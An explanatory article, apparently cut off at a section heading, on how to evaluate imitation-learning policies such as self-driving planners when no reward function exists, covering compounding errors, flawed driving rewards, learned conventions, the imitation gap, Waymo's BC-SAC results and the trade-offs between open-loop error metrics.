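# Evaluating Imitation Learning When No Reward Function Exists

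## Imitation learning and the missing reward

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to copy someone's behavior from recordings of them doing a task. Engineers apply it to robots, game-playing programs and self-driving cars. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward, so someone must first define that reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives driving a car and holding a conversation as examples of tasks where experts can supply demonstrations but a good reward is difficult to design.

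Imitation learning avoids the need for a reward function during training, but the lack of one is still a problem during evaluation, because researchers usually use reward to measure whether a system works.

### One car, one junction

A self-driving car is approaching a junction where it has to give way. Ten times a second, its computer receives the car's speed, the distance to the give-way line and the positions of nearby vehicles (together, the state), and outputs a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. The rule that determines these outputs from the state is the *policy*, which is usually a neural network.

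The *expert* is the person or system whose recorded behaviour the builders want to imitate. Here it is a commuter who has driven through this junction two hundred times in a car that logs everything. She need not be a perfect driver, so some researchers dislike the word. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, prefer "teacher" and would reserve "expert" for sources that have been shown to be optimal. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, keep "expert", the more common word, because "teacher" already has another technical meaning. One logged drive, including everything the car observed and everything the commuter did, is a *demonstration*.

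*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest way to get a policy from two hundred demonstrations. It shows the network each recorded state, compares the network's output with what the commuter did, adjusts the network to shrink the difference, and repeats. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a program to label photographs. Each demonstration records one choice per moment, so even if the commuter turns right on four days out of five, it shows only the turn she made that day.

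A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action. The total over one attempt is the *return*, and a higher return means better performance. For the junction, the reward might be −1 for every second until the car is across and −100 for a collision. A car that crosses safely in twelve seconds then has a return of −12.

A *rollout* is one run of a policy in a simulator or on a road, and whether an evaluation uses rollouts greatly affects what it can detect. In *open-loop* evaluation, the evaluator feeds the policy the recorded states in order and measures how far each output is from the commuter's action. The outputs don't affect later states, so if the policy outputs throttle where she braked, the next recorded state still shows a car that has braked. In *closed-loop* evaluation, the output moves the car, and the policy has to continue from wherever the car ends up.

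### How small errors grow

Suppose the cloned policy brakes slightly late. The car is now half a metre further along, at a speed the commuter never had at that spot. No demonstration contains this state, so the network's output there is partly a guess, and a poor guess takes the car to an even less familiar state. Open-loop evaluation doesn't reveal this accumulation of errors because it gives the policy the commuter's next recorded state at each step, regardless of what the policy just did.

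Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic worst-case account of how these errors compound. Let ε be the probability that the policy errs in a state drawn from the expert's recordings, and let the task last T steps. The chance that the policy makes a first mistake during the task is at most about Tε. In the worst case, that mistake leads to states missing from the recordings, and the policy errs on all the remaining steps, up to T of them. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be as many as T²ε. If a ten-second approach involves a hundred decisions and the error rate is one in a thousand, isolated errors would average one wrong decision in every ten approaches, compared with ten in every approach in the worst case.

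Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), runs the policy, asks the expert what she would have done in the states it reached, and adds her answers to the training data. For tasks where the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, the growth is then roughly proportional to T. However, DAgger requires an expert who is still available to answer questions.

For continuous controls such as steering, error can in theory grow faster than T². *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes cases in which the error on the driven path is exponentially larger than the error on the expert's recorded states. But compounding is not inevitable. In simulated locomotion tasks, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found cloning competitive for a simple walker and clearly worse for a humanoid and a dog. In earlier experiments on similar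 tasks, with networks that could represent the expert, error depended little on the length of the task. Together, the results suggest that compounding is caused mainly by networks that cannot represent the expert, and secondarily by a shortage of data.

An evaluator can't tell in advance which case applies, and a skilled expert makes the problem worse, because a commuter who never drifts wide never demonstrates how to recover from it. *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (2024), a study of racing, notes that similar actions do not usually produce similar driven paths unless the demonstrations cover the possible states extensively, and that the best drivers are too precise to provide that coverage.

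### Scoring by return

Most research papers therefore run the policy and report its return. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) calls performance against the true reward "the standard evaluation strategy for imitation learning". Gavenski and colleagues reviewed the literature and also found that reward-based measures were the most common.

A raw return means little to a reader who doesn't know the task, so researchers put it on a scale:

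score = (policy's return − random policy's return) ÷ (expert's return − random policy's return)

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and the expert scores 1. In MountainCar, a standard test problem, an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley and loses one point per time step until it reaches a flag. *Self-Supervised Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2023) reports a return of −200 for the random policy, −98.03 for the expert and −99.35 for the paper's imitator. The imitator is 100.65 points above random and the expert is 101.97 above, so the imitator's score is the ratio of the two, 0.99.

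The best-known use of the scale is in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), which tested an influential new method on nine simulated control problems. On most of the harder ones, the new method reached at least 70% of expert performance with nearly every amount of data tried. On a simulated humanoid, it equalled the expert, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. Two older methods scored below 0 on a four-legged robot, meaning they did worse than acting at random. These figures depend a good deal on the set-up. Ho and Ermon reported that their method beat its rivals on MountainCar, but when Monteiro and colleagues ran it there, it earned a reward of −200 and scored 0.

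The return needed to score 1 also depends on the expert. Gavenski and colleagues describe a task where the optimal return is 100 points, a random policy earns 0 and the expert earns 75. An imitator that earns 75 scores 1, even though it falls 25 points short of the optimum. One that earns 150 scores 2, and presumably no longer behaves like its expert.

Even an accurate score of 1 can hide the difference that matters. In the junction example, the reward is −1 per second and −100 for a collision. The commuter slows early, stops at the line for two seconds and crosses, all in twelve seconds. Policy A does the same. Policy B arrives fast, brakes hard at the last moment, waits with the front of the vehicle over the line and then crosses, also in twelve seconds. A cyclist passing in front would not consider the two policies equal, but both have a return of −12. If a random policy averages −60,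 both score 48 ÷ 48 = 1.

Monteiro and colleagues make the same point with a maze. Two routes to the exit are equally long, but on one of them the floor has a slight chance of breaking. A cautious expert always takes the safer route, but an imitator that takes the other one can collect the same reward. This can happen because the reward doesn't depend on the behaviour, as with policy B's braking, or because the reward does reflect the harm but the test is too short for the harm to occur. Gavenski and colleagues put the usual number of test episodes at 10 or 100. If the floor breaks once in a thousand crossings, an imitator that crosses it once per episode has about a 90% chance of finishing 100 episodes unharmed.

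Return does reveal some failures that comparison with the expert's path can miss. An imitator might follow the commuter's path almost exactly, then stop at the line and never set off again. Its return would be very low even though most of its path matches hers.

### The circularity

All of this assumes that a reward function is available for scoring. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, point out that anyone who has the reward function could train a policy on it directly and would not need to imitate. Ho and Ermon, for example, chose tasks with a known reward, used reinforcement learning on that reward to produce the experts, recorded the experts, withheld the reward from the imitators, and then used it to score them.

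Scoring a learning method with a reward hidden from it is defensible as a laboratory test, because a method that does well on nine tasks with known rewards may do well on a tenth without one. But the test provides no way to score performance on the tenth task. For example, a team with two hundred recordings of a commuter and no reward function can't calculate a score.

The reward also tends to influence the methods being evaluated, because researchers commonly use the return to choose hyperparameters, settings such as network size that they fix before training. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) describes a typical procedure, which evaluates each configuration ten times during training, with ten rollouts each time, and keeps the configuration with the highest average reward. Hussenot and colleagues compared ways of choosing hyperparameters without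 a reward and found that choosing them by return can greatly overstate how well a method would do where no reward is available.

### Three ways for a reward to be missing

People who say that a task "has no reward function" may mean quite different things, and each calls for its own kind of evaluation.

They may mean that the expert has a reward that nobody else can observe. On this view, the commuter trades time against risk at her own rate, and the imitator should do as well as she does by that standard. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) frames imitation this way, as behaving like the expert "with respect to performance on the unknown cost function" (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed). Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when the reward is unobserved, recordings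 alone cannot determine a policy's expected reward. In their example, a following car either accelerates (1) or doesn't (0), the outcome equals the action, and the reward is α times the outcome, where only the driver knows α. A policy that accelerates with probability p has an expected reward of αp, which cannot be calculated from any number of recordings because they contain no information about α.

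If the human accelerates 90% of the time, a clone that does the same earns 0.9α, the same as the human, whatever α is. A policy that always accelerates earns α, which is better if α is positive and worse if it is negative. Matching the expert is therefore safe under any value of the hidden reward, provided that the imitator has the information the expert used. Bareinboim and colleagues also describe driving data filmed by drones, which do not record the brake lights of the car in front. In their toy version, the human reacts to the light and always gets the outcome right. A clone that cannot see the light but accelerates just as often as the human gets it right half the time.

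A second group of speakers has many criteria but no agreed way to combine them. Gavenski and colleagues list several that researchers measure for driving: traffic infractions, distance travelled, the gap to the vehicle ahead, and time to collision (how soon two vehicles would meet if both carried on as they were). Almost everyone agrees that fewer collisions are better, but it is harder to weigh one criterion against another. To penalise policy B's hard braking, somebody would first have to decide how many seconds of delay one hard stop is worth, and then do the same for a close pass and a blocked cycle lane. A reward function for driving has to settle all of these trade-offs, and the ones that researchers have written so far often have flaws. Keeping the criteria separate avoids having to settle them, but leaves no single number for comparing policies when one is safer and another is quicker.

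In other tasks, the goal is to reproduce human behaviour. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* starts from the fact that road tests of self-driving cars are slow, expensive and potentially dangerous, so developers want to test in simulation. A simulation is useful only if the other cars in it drive as people do. If one commuter in twenty creeps over the line at a junction, one simulated commuter in twenty should too. Even the right reward for good driving would not help here, because it would favour simulated drivers who are better than the real ones.

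Driving planners, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path, are mainly a case of unweighted criteria, because their builders want safe, prompt and comfortable driving but cannot agree on how to weigh these goals against each other. Many planners nevertheless learn by imitation, on the assumption that human drivers have struck an acceptable balance. For simulated road users, the models that play drivers, cyclists and pedestrians in a traffic simulator, the target is human behaviour itself. The same is true of human proxies, which are models trained on human data to stand in for a person when developers test how well an AI system works with a partner. Proxies show most clearly that a task's reward can be the wrong measure of a model. A cooperative cooking game awards points for serving dishes, but a proxy that serves more than people do is a worse proxy because it represents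 their play less accurately.

The same network can be judged differently depending on its use. A policy that brakes late at a junction is faulty as a car's planner, but it performs well as one of the other drivers in a simulator if the people in the recordings brake late about as often.

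## Deciding whether to match the expert

Before measuring how closely a policy matches its expert, an evaluator has to decide whether matching the expert is the goal or only a means to good performance. A team building a car's planner might want a commuter's recordings only because she crosses a junction safely and promptly. That team would welcome a policy that crosses better in some other way.

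The team might also need her habits because other people rely on them. When she slows early, the oncoming driver takes it as an offer to let him go first, and a car that slowed early for some other reason would mislead him. In this role she is a source of *conventions*, which are workable ways to coordinate, chosen from several, that work only if others follow them too.

A traffic simulator should reproduce the expert's driving, including her bad habits, so the evaluator should measure how closely the imitator matches her. When the goal is to learn conventions, the imitator has to match only part of her behaviour. When the goal is to perform well, closeness to the expert is a substitute for a reward that nobody has written, so its value depends on how well people could write one.

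### Rewards that favour a crash

Researchers have so far written poor reward functions for autonomous driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning and studied ten of them closely. They devised eight sanity checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

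| Check | What to look for |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of for an outcome |
| 2. Preference order | A higher return for a drive that people agree is worse |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A positive case for driving at a crash rate that people would not accept |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad habits in trained policies that the reward encourages, such as circling to collect progress points |
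| 5. Missing attributes | No term for something that matters, such as passenger comfort |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms for one outcome, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill that both cover damage to the car |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers who adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked right |
| 8. Incomplete description | A publication that omits part of the problem, such as what ends an episode |

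The second check needs only arithmetic. Almost anyone would prefer a car that stays parked to one that drives well for half its journey and then crashes. The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts up to 2 points for straying into another lane, up to 2 for driving on the pavement, and 0.00002 for a completely wrecked car. On a one-kilometre route, the crashing car earns 500 points for distance and 3 for reaching 60 km/h, then loses 2 for ending up in the wrong lane and a negligible amount for the wreck. Its return is 501, compared with 0 for the parked car and 1,003 for a car that arrives safely.

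Knox and colleagues could do this calculation for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. (One of the seven came from a car-racing video game, where this matters less.)

The third check catches the other two. It asks how often a drive must succeed before the reward favours driving over waiting. One of the two, a 2018 reward for crossing junctions, deducts 0.01 per time step of 0.2 seconds, deducts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. A successful four-second crossing takes 20 steps, so it returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second time limit returns −1. If p is the success rate at which driving and waiting are equally good, then

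−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p = 9.1 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 0.835.

Any policy that crosses successfully more than 83.5% of the time therefore scores better by driving. That threshold is about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving scores better even with a collision every 0.11 km. Knox and colleagues compared all nine rewards with estimates of human crash rates, and none of them required a policy to be as safe as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as that teenager would score better by driving.

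One argument for such lenient rewards is that a car penalised heavily for every collision early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper weight as the policy improves. The argument also applies only to training. If the same reward is used for evaluation, the score can rise as the driving gets more dangerous.

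Later rewards have not clearly fixed this. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that designers still often formulated the safety, comfort and progress terms poorly, and that many rewards did not account for the driving context. Some deduct the same amount for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed.

A good driving reward may still be possible. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation already does this for a statistical life, which it valued at $11.6 million in 2020. But even a simple-looking term can be hard to get right. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the route completed. One taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, and another cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both get the same average reward, but few passengers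 would consider them equally good.

### Conventions that a score cannot identify

Even with a perfect reward, an agent would still have to fit in with people. *Self-play* trains an agent with copies of itself, using only a reward. It works very well for two-player games like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because a fully converged strategy is safe against any opponent. In a cooperative task, success also depends on what the partner expects.

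*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) uses a small traffic game in which ten simulated cars move around a grid, gaining 1 point for each goal reached and losing 5 for hitting another car. Across 20 groups trained from scratch, some learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Cars did well in their own group but worse when moved into a group that used the other side. Both conventions work equally well, so a group's own score doesn't show which side the local people drive on.

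With 20 observed moves, two for each car, the cars usually learned to drive on the correct side of the road. That was far too few moves to train a competent driver by cloning. But the recordings only had to select the convention, because the cars could learn the skill of driving from the reward. An evaluator in this position might reasonably check whether a policy keeps to the correct side and yields when people expect it to, and ignore most other differences from the expert.

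Even a small task can have thousands of possible conventions. In another of Lerer and Peysakhovich's tasks, a speaker uses one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and agents from separately trained pairs could not understand each other. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022) applies the same reasoning to real language, arguing that self-play agents with a free-form channel would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

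The loss can be large in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a pair who use the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card". The code works for that pair, but no other partner would understand it. Other-Play, a method from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), tries to prevent such codes by shuffling the colours during training, though agents can still agree that a hint of any colour means one particular move.

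*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) tested Other-Play agents in three-player games. They averaged 23.98 points with copies of themselves, 17.36 with agents from separate runs of the same method, and 12.18 in mixed teams with a policy cloned from human games. Agents trained by a rival method that avoids conventions scored 20.52, 20.41 and 13.10 in the same three settings. Choosing by self-play score would therefore favor Other-Play, which did worse with both other kinds of partner. Both methods did poorly with the human-like policy, so avoiding private conventions is not enough to learn the ones people use.

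When people have written their convention down, a developer may not need recordings. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), AI coding agents write Hanabi policies for partners who all follow the same published conventions. The agents are still told that the policy with the highest self-play score may not be the best partner, because the conventions leave some choices open.

Conventions sometimes differ in value, and can then be distinguished by score. In the Stag Hunt, a player gets 1 point for gathering a plant, and two players get 5 each for catching a stag together. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's runs, ordinary self-play never learned to hunt, because a beginner who hunts usually hunts alone and gets nothing. Adding observations of hunters often solved the problem. Even so, hunting is better than gathering only when another player also hunts.

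*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) found that an agent's results in a seven-player strategy game similarly depended on how the other players were trained. A self-play agent did no better than average when playing against agents trained on human games, and an agent trained on human games lost badly against self-play agents.

The evidence from driving is mixed. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without human recordings. The policies negotiated intersections without collisions in constructed tests, but they ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. The second fault would be expected of policies that had only driven among copies of themselves. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) obtained the best results to date on one driving benchmark, and strong results on another, without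 training on human paths, but it predicts that the most capable real-world policies will combine self-play with human data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that half an hour of recordings cut at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic from 2.1% to under 1%.

### Copying people and cooperating with them

It is tempting to conclude that a good partner for people should behave as people do. A small calculation shows why this is wrong.

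Two cars meet at a narrow bridge, and there are two conventions, A and B, for who goes first. Among human drivers, 90% follow A and 10% follow B. An encounter scores 1 if both drivers follow the same convention and 0 otherwise. A policy that copies the population follows A 90% of the time, so its average score with human drivers is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

| Policy | Average with people | Average with a copy of itself |
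| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the population | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Always A | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Always B | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Self-play gives "always A" and "always B" the same score, although one of them does nine times as well when playing with people. It also ranks the only realistic policy last.

"Always A" is a better partner for people than the copying policy, because the copying policy sometimes follows B with a person who follows A. A partner that could tell the other driver's convention from how their car approaches could average up to 1.

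But suppose the team wants a model of a person to test its car against. "Always A" is then a bad model, because a car that always follows A would score 1.00 against it, and the team would never learn that the car fails with one real driver in ten. The same car scores 0.90 against the copying policy, which matches its success rate with real drivers. A model of a person should therefore match people. A good partner should respond to them, so its evaluator should measure how encounters turn out instead of how human the partner looks.

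The gap between copying people and always following A depends on how divided people are. It is widest when three in four people follow A, in which case copying earns 0.625 and always following A earns 0.75. When everyone follows A, the two strategies are the same.

### When the expert is the wrong guide

If the expert is only a means to good driving, her mistakes are a clear reason not to match her. If she creeps over the line once in twenty approaches, a perfect copy of her will too. Measures of closeness also tend to treat all departures from her path alike, so they penalise half a metre towards the kerb as much as half a metre towards a cyclist.

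Matching the expert is safe under an unknown reward only if the imitator has the information that the expert used, and often it doesn't. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two doors, one hiding treasure worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. The expert knows which is which and always opens the right one. An imitator who doesn't know sees the expert open each door half the time, copies that, and averages 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. Listening at the doors first has a reward of −1 and would reveal where the tiger is, for a total of 9, but the demonstrations never include listening because the expert doesn't need to do it.

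This is the *imitation gap*, where behaviour that is right given what the expert observes is wrong given what the imitator observes. Vuorio and colleagues also describe a robot that learns to pick fruit by imitating people who can feel whether it is ripe. The robot has no sense of touch, so it should turn a doubtful fruit around and look at the other side, which the people rarely need to do.

Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *IGDrivSim*, looked for the gap in driving. Their motivating example is a car in fog that learns from a car in clear weather. It should slow down, but the recordings show only driving at normal speed. They began with a maze in which the expert could always see the goal and the imitator could see only nearby squares. Cloning this expert failed because the expert never had to search for the goal. Cloning an expert with the same narrow view as the imitator succeeded,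 so the difference in view caused the failure.

They then used recordings of real traffic and restricted what the simulated car could observe. For each restriction, they compared cloning alone with cloning plus a small penalty for every time step in a collision or off the road. The most severe restriction let the car see only a cone reaching four metres ahead, about the length of a car. Here, the penalty reduced the share of time steps spent in collision from 5.73% to 3.70%, but increased the average distance from the human's path from 4.19 to 4.60 metres. An evaluator who ranked the two policies by closeness to the human's path would have chosen the one that spent more time in collision.

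The share of scenarios with any collision fell only from 25.2% to 24.7%, so the penalty mostly shortened collisions instead of preventing them. In four of the six settings, including the one with no added restriction, the penalty made the policy both safer and closer to the human. Safety and closeness clearly conflicted only under an extreme restriction. Foggy roads and blocked cameras do occur, but Grislain and colleagues' figures give little reason to expect this conflict for a car with good sensors.

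### Waymo's test of imitation alone

Rare situations are also difficult, because few recordings show what to do in them. In 2018, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale reported in *ChauffeurNet* that plain cloning could not handle complex driving even with 30 million examples. Another team at Waymo, the self-driving company, tested the problem most directly. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They sorted the segments by difficulty, using a classifier that estimated how likely Waymo's planner would be to crash or nearly crash in each one.

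They compared four methods. Two only imitated: behavioural cloning, and MGAIL, which trains in closed loop to produce behaviour like the expert's. The third, SAC, used only reinforcement learning. The fourth, BC-SAC, combined cloning with reinforcement learning by maximising

expected return + λ × average log-probability of the expert's actions,

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward covered only safety. It deducted points when the car came within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge, with larger deductions the further it went. In familiar situations both terms guide the policy, and in unfamiliar ones the reward takes over.

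The table gives the results after training on the hardest tenth of segments. A failure is any collision or departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered as a share of the human's.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
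| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combination had 38% fewer failures than the better imitator and 40% fewer than reinforcement learning alone. Over all segments, MGAIL covered more of the route than the combination and failed slightly less often, though the difference in failures is only about as large as the variation between training runs. Imitation alone therefore did at least as well in ordinary traffic.

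The test favours imitation because the other vehicles replay their recorded movements and can't react. If the tested car stops where the human drove on, the recorded car behind drives into it. This kind of collision accounted for 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures that Lu and colleagues examined, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL. Some of BC-SAC's recorded failures therefore occurred only because it departed from the human's path, and real drivers might have braked. MGAIL's failures more often involved clipping something or leaving the road, which the researchers attribute to the lack of any explicit penalty for collisions, since a slight scrape on an otherwise human-looking path barely affects an imitation score.

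### Safety as a limit, style as a match

Most of these objections are about safety, where people agree much more than they do about style. This suggests that builders could state the safety requirement explicitly and use the expert for everything else, such as how early to brake and when to let another driver in. BC-SAC does a version of this. Its reward covers only collisions and road edges, and it learns driving style by imitation.

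BC-SAC adds the two parts together, however, so a sufficiently human style can make up for some extra risk, at a rate set by λ. An evaluator can prevent this by setting a maximum failure rate as a constraint, rejecting every policy above it, and ranking the rest by closeness to people. Lu and colleagues left explicit constraints to future work, but an evaluator could apply one to their figures. With a limit of 5% on the hardest segments, cloning fails, and MGAIL ranks first among the other three if the evaluator uses progress as a crude measure of closeness. With a limit of 3%, only BC-SAC passes. Because the limit determines which policy wins, it needs a justification, perhaps a comparison with human drivers' crash rates, as in the third sanity check.

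Safety and style are also hard to separate fully. In one of the Waymo examples, the policy trained only on reward slowed down in the middle of a junction and a car hit it from behind. BC-SAC kept a normal speed and got through. The car behind was a replay and couldn't brake, so the example exaggerates the danger, but other people's safety on real roads also depends partly on a car doing what they expect.

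For a planner, the division is still probably the best option. It requires agreement on a limit for collisions, which is much easier to reach than agreement on a penalty for every hard stop and every second of delay. The division is unsuitable for simulated road users, whose scores should fall if they never make the mistakes real drivers make.

### Choosing whom to match

"The expert" may be one person or thousands. Two hundred recordings of one commuter define a different target from one recording of each of two hundred commuters, even though the amount of data is the same.

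Matching one person makes sense for a car that should drive as its owner does, or a robot that works beside one colleague. But an evaluator can't distinguish a driver's quirks from the conventions of the road using her recordings alone. If she always flashes her lights before turning, the evaluator needs other people's recordings to learn whether anyone else does.

Averaging over people works for some quantities, such as the gap drivers leave to the car ahead, but it fails where people divide into groups. If half the drivers at the narrow bridge speed up to go first and half stop, their average is a slow crawl onto the bridge. Nobody drives like that, and an oncoming driver couldn't tell what it meant.

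A simulator needs to reproduce the full variety of behaviour, including how each individual behaves over time. The 90% figure for convention A could mean that nine people in ten always follow A, or that everyone follows A nine times in ten. The chance of seeing A in all ten meetings with the same person is 90% in the first population, but 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%, in the second. A model that chooses afresh at every meeting has the right frequencies for a single meeting in both cases, but it only represents the second population. The difference matters to a partner, who could learn a consistent person's convention from one meeting. An evaluator needs several recordings of each person, labelled by person, to tell the two populations apart.

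Knox and colleagues note that values and driving culture can differ substantially between regions, so one reward function may not suit them all. One reference population may not suit them all either. The recordings in *Imitation Is Not Enough* come from San Francisco and those in *IGDrivSim* from six American cities, and a planner that matches them closely could still be a poor fit for Naples.

Builders often narrow the population further by selecting the better demonstrations. Cornelisse and colleagues imitated only the car that made each recording, because its path is typically the highest quality. This is sensible for a planner, but it would discard all the other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians in the scene, whom a traffic simulator has to reproduce.

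The mix of situations needs the same care as the mix of people, because it can change which method does better. With the same policies and the same definition of failure, the combined method did clearly better than MGAIL on Waymo's hardest segments but slightly worse over all segments.

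## Comparing actions in recorded situations

An open-loop test is the easiest way to measure how closely the learner's actions match the expert's. It requires no simulator and no further help from the expert, and it can cover millions of situations.

### Running the test

The evaluator first sets aside whole demonstrations that the policy will never train on, rather than random moments, because neighbouring moments are nearly identical. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) cuts 30-second drives into 16-second examples (5 seconds of history and 11 of future) and starts a new example every 1.5 seconds, so two neighbouring examples share 14.5 seconds. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the policy has already seen most of the future it has to predict.

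Holding out whole drives fixes this, but the held-out drives may still come from the same people and places as the training data. The evaluator should hold out every recording of some commuters if the policy has to imitate commuters it has never observed, and every recording of some junctions if it will drive at new ones. The right test for a car that should drive as its owner does is the owner's later drives.

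The result can depend heavily on where the policy is tested. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained policies in one simulated town and tested them there and in a second town with different weather. One policy's squared steering error rose from 0.0007 in the first town to 0.0066 in the second, and the share of trips it completed fell from 84% to 4%.

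The evaluator then gives the policy only what it could have observed in each held-out situation and scores its output against the human's action. Averaging scores within each drive before averaging across drives prevents a few long recordings from dominating the result. The margin of error should depend on the number of drives, because a thousand moments from one drive contain much less information than a thousand from different drives.

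### Choosing a score

| Score | Calculation | Where it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | Square the difference between the policy's number and the human's, then average | One sensible action per situation, and large mistakes matter most |
| Absolute error | Average the size of the difference | The same, but with less weight on large mistakes |
| Top-k accuracy | Share of situations where the human's action is among the policy's k most probable | A short list of possible actions, such as chess moves |
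| Cross-entropy | Average of −ln p, where p is the probability the policy gave the human's action | People choose differently in the same situation |
| Average displacement error | Distance in metres between the predicted and human positions, averaged over the path | Following a path closely |
| Final displacement error | The same distance at the last moment only | Where the car ends up |
| Minimum over k samples | Error of the closest of k predicted paths | Forecasting what other road users might do |

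If a predicted path is 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres from the human's at four successive moments, the average displacement error is 1.5 metres and the final displacement error is 3 metres. Both measures compare positions at the same instant, so they penalise timing errors heavily. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that follows the human's path exactly but one second late has an error of 15 metres, about the width of four lanes.

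Cross-entropy is a likelihood score, and lower is better. A policy scores 0.69 if it gives the human's action a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gives that action a probability of 0.01. The policy has to output probabilities, and evaluators usually have to divide continuous quantities such as position into bins. Two policies' scores are comparable only if they use the same bins.

Taking the minimum error over several samples is reasonable for a forecaster, which should cover everything another driver might plausibly do. Baniodeh and colleagues, for example, group 64 sampled futures into 12 representative paths and score the closest. The minimum is misleading for a planner, because the car can follow only one path and the planner can't identify in advance which one will be closest to the human's.

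### Two ways round an obstacle

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide lane. Half of the human drivers pass 2 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 2 metres to the right. A policy that always aims at an offset of x metres from the centre has an expected squared error of

½(x − 2)² + ½(x + 2)² = x² + 4.

This is smallest at x = 0, so the policy with the best squared error drives straight into the obstacle.

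A policy that copies the human mix picks a side at random. It picks the side the recorded driver took half the time, with no error, and is otherwise 4 metres away, for a squared error of 16. Its mean squared error is 8, twice that of the policy that crashes.

Absolute error doesn't distinguish the two policies. The policy that aims at the middle is always 2 metres from the human. The copy is 0 metres away half the time and 4 metres away the other half, which also averages 2. Every fixed offset between −2 and 2 has an average absolute error of 2, whether or not the car would hit anything.

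The cross-entropy calculation divides the lane into left, middle and right. The copy gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each. The other two policies in this table give 0.98 to their preferred option and 0.01 to each of the others, because the score would be infinite if a human chose an option with zero probability.

| Policy | Squared error | Absolute error | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
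| Aims at the middle | 4 | 2 | 4.61 |
| Always passes on the left | 8 | 2 | 2.31 |
| Copies the human mix | 8 | 2 | 0.69 |

Only the likelihood score ranks the copy first. It also distinguishes the copy from the policy that always passes on the left, which is safe but represents only half of the drivers.

The minimum error over several samples would also give the copy a good score, but it is easy to exploit. A policy could output six paths, one passing the obstacle on the left, one passing it on the right and four running into it. One of the six always matches the human's path, so the minimum error is 0, even though two-thirds of the paths end in a crash.

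Likelihood has its own weakness because it ignores the consequences of actions. A copy might pass on the left 49.5% of the time, pass on the right 49.5% of the time and hit the obstacle 1% of the time. Its cross-entropy would be 0.70 instead of 0.69, and an evaluator could easily dismiss that difference as noise even though the copy crashes about once in every hundred passes.

### What a small error can lead to

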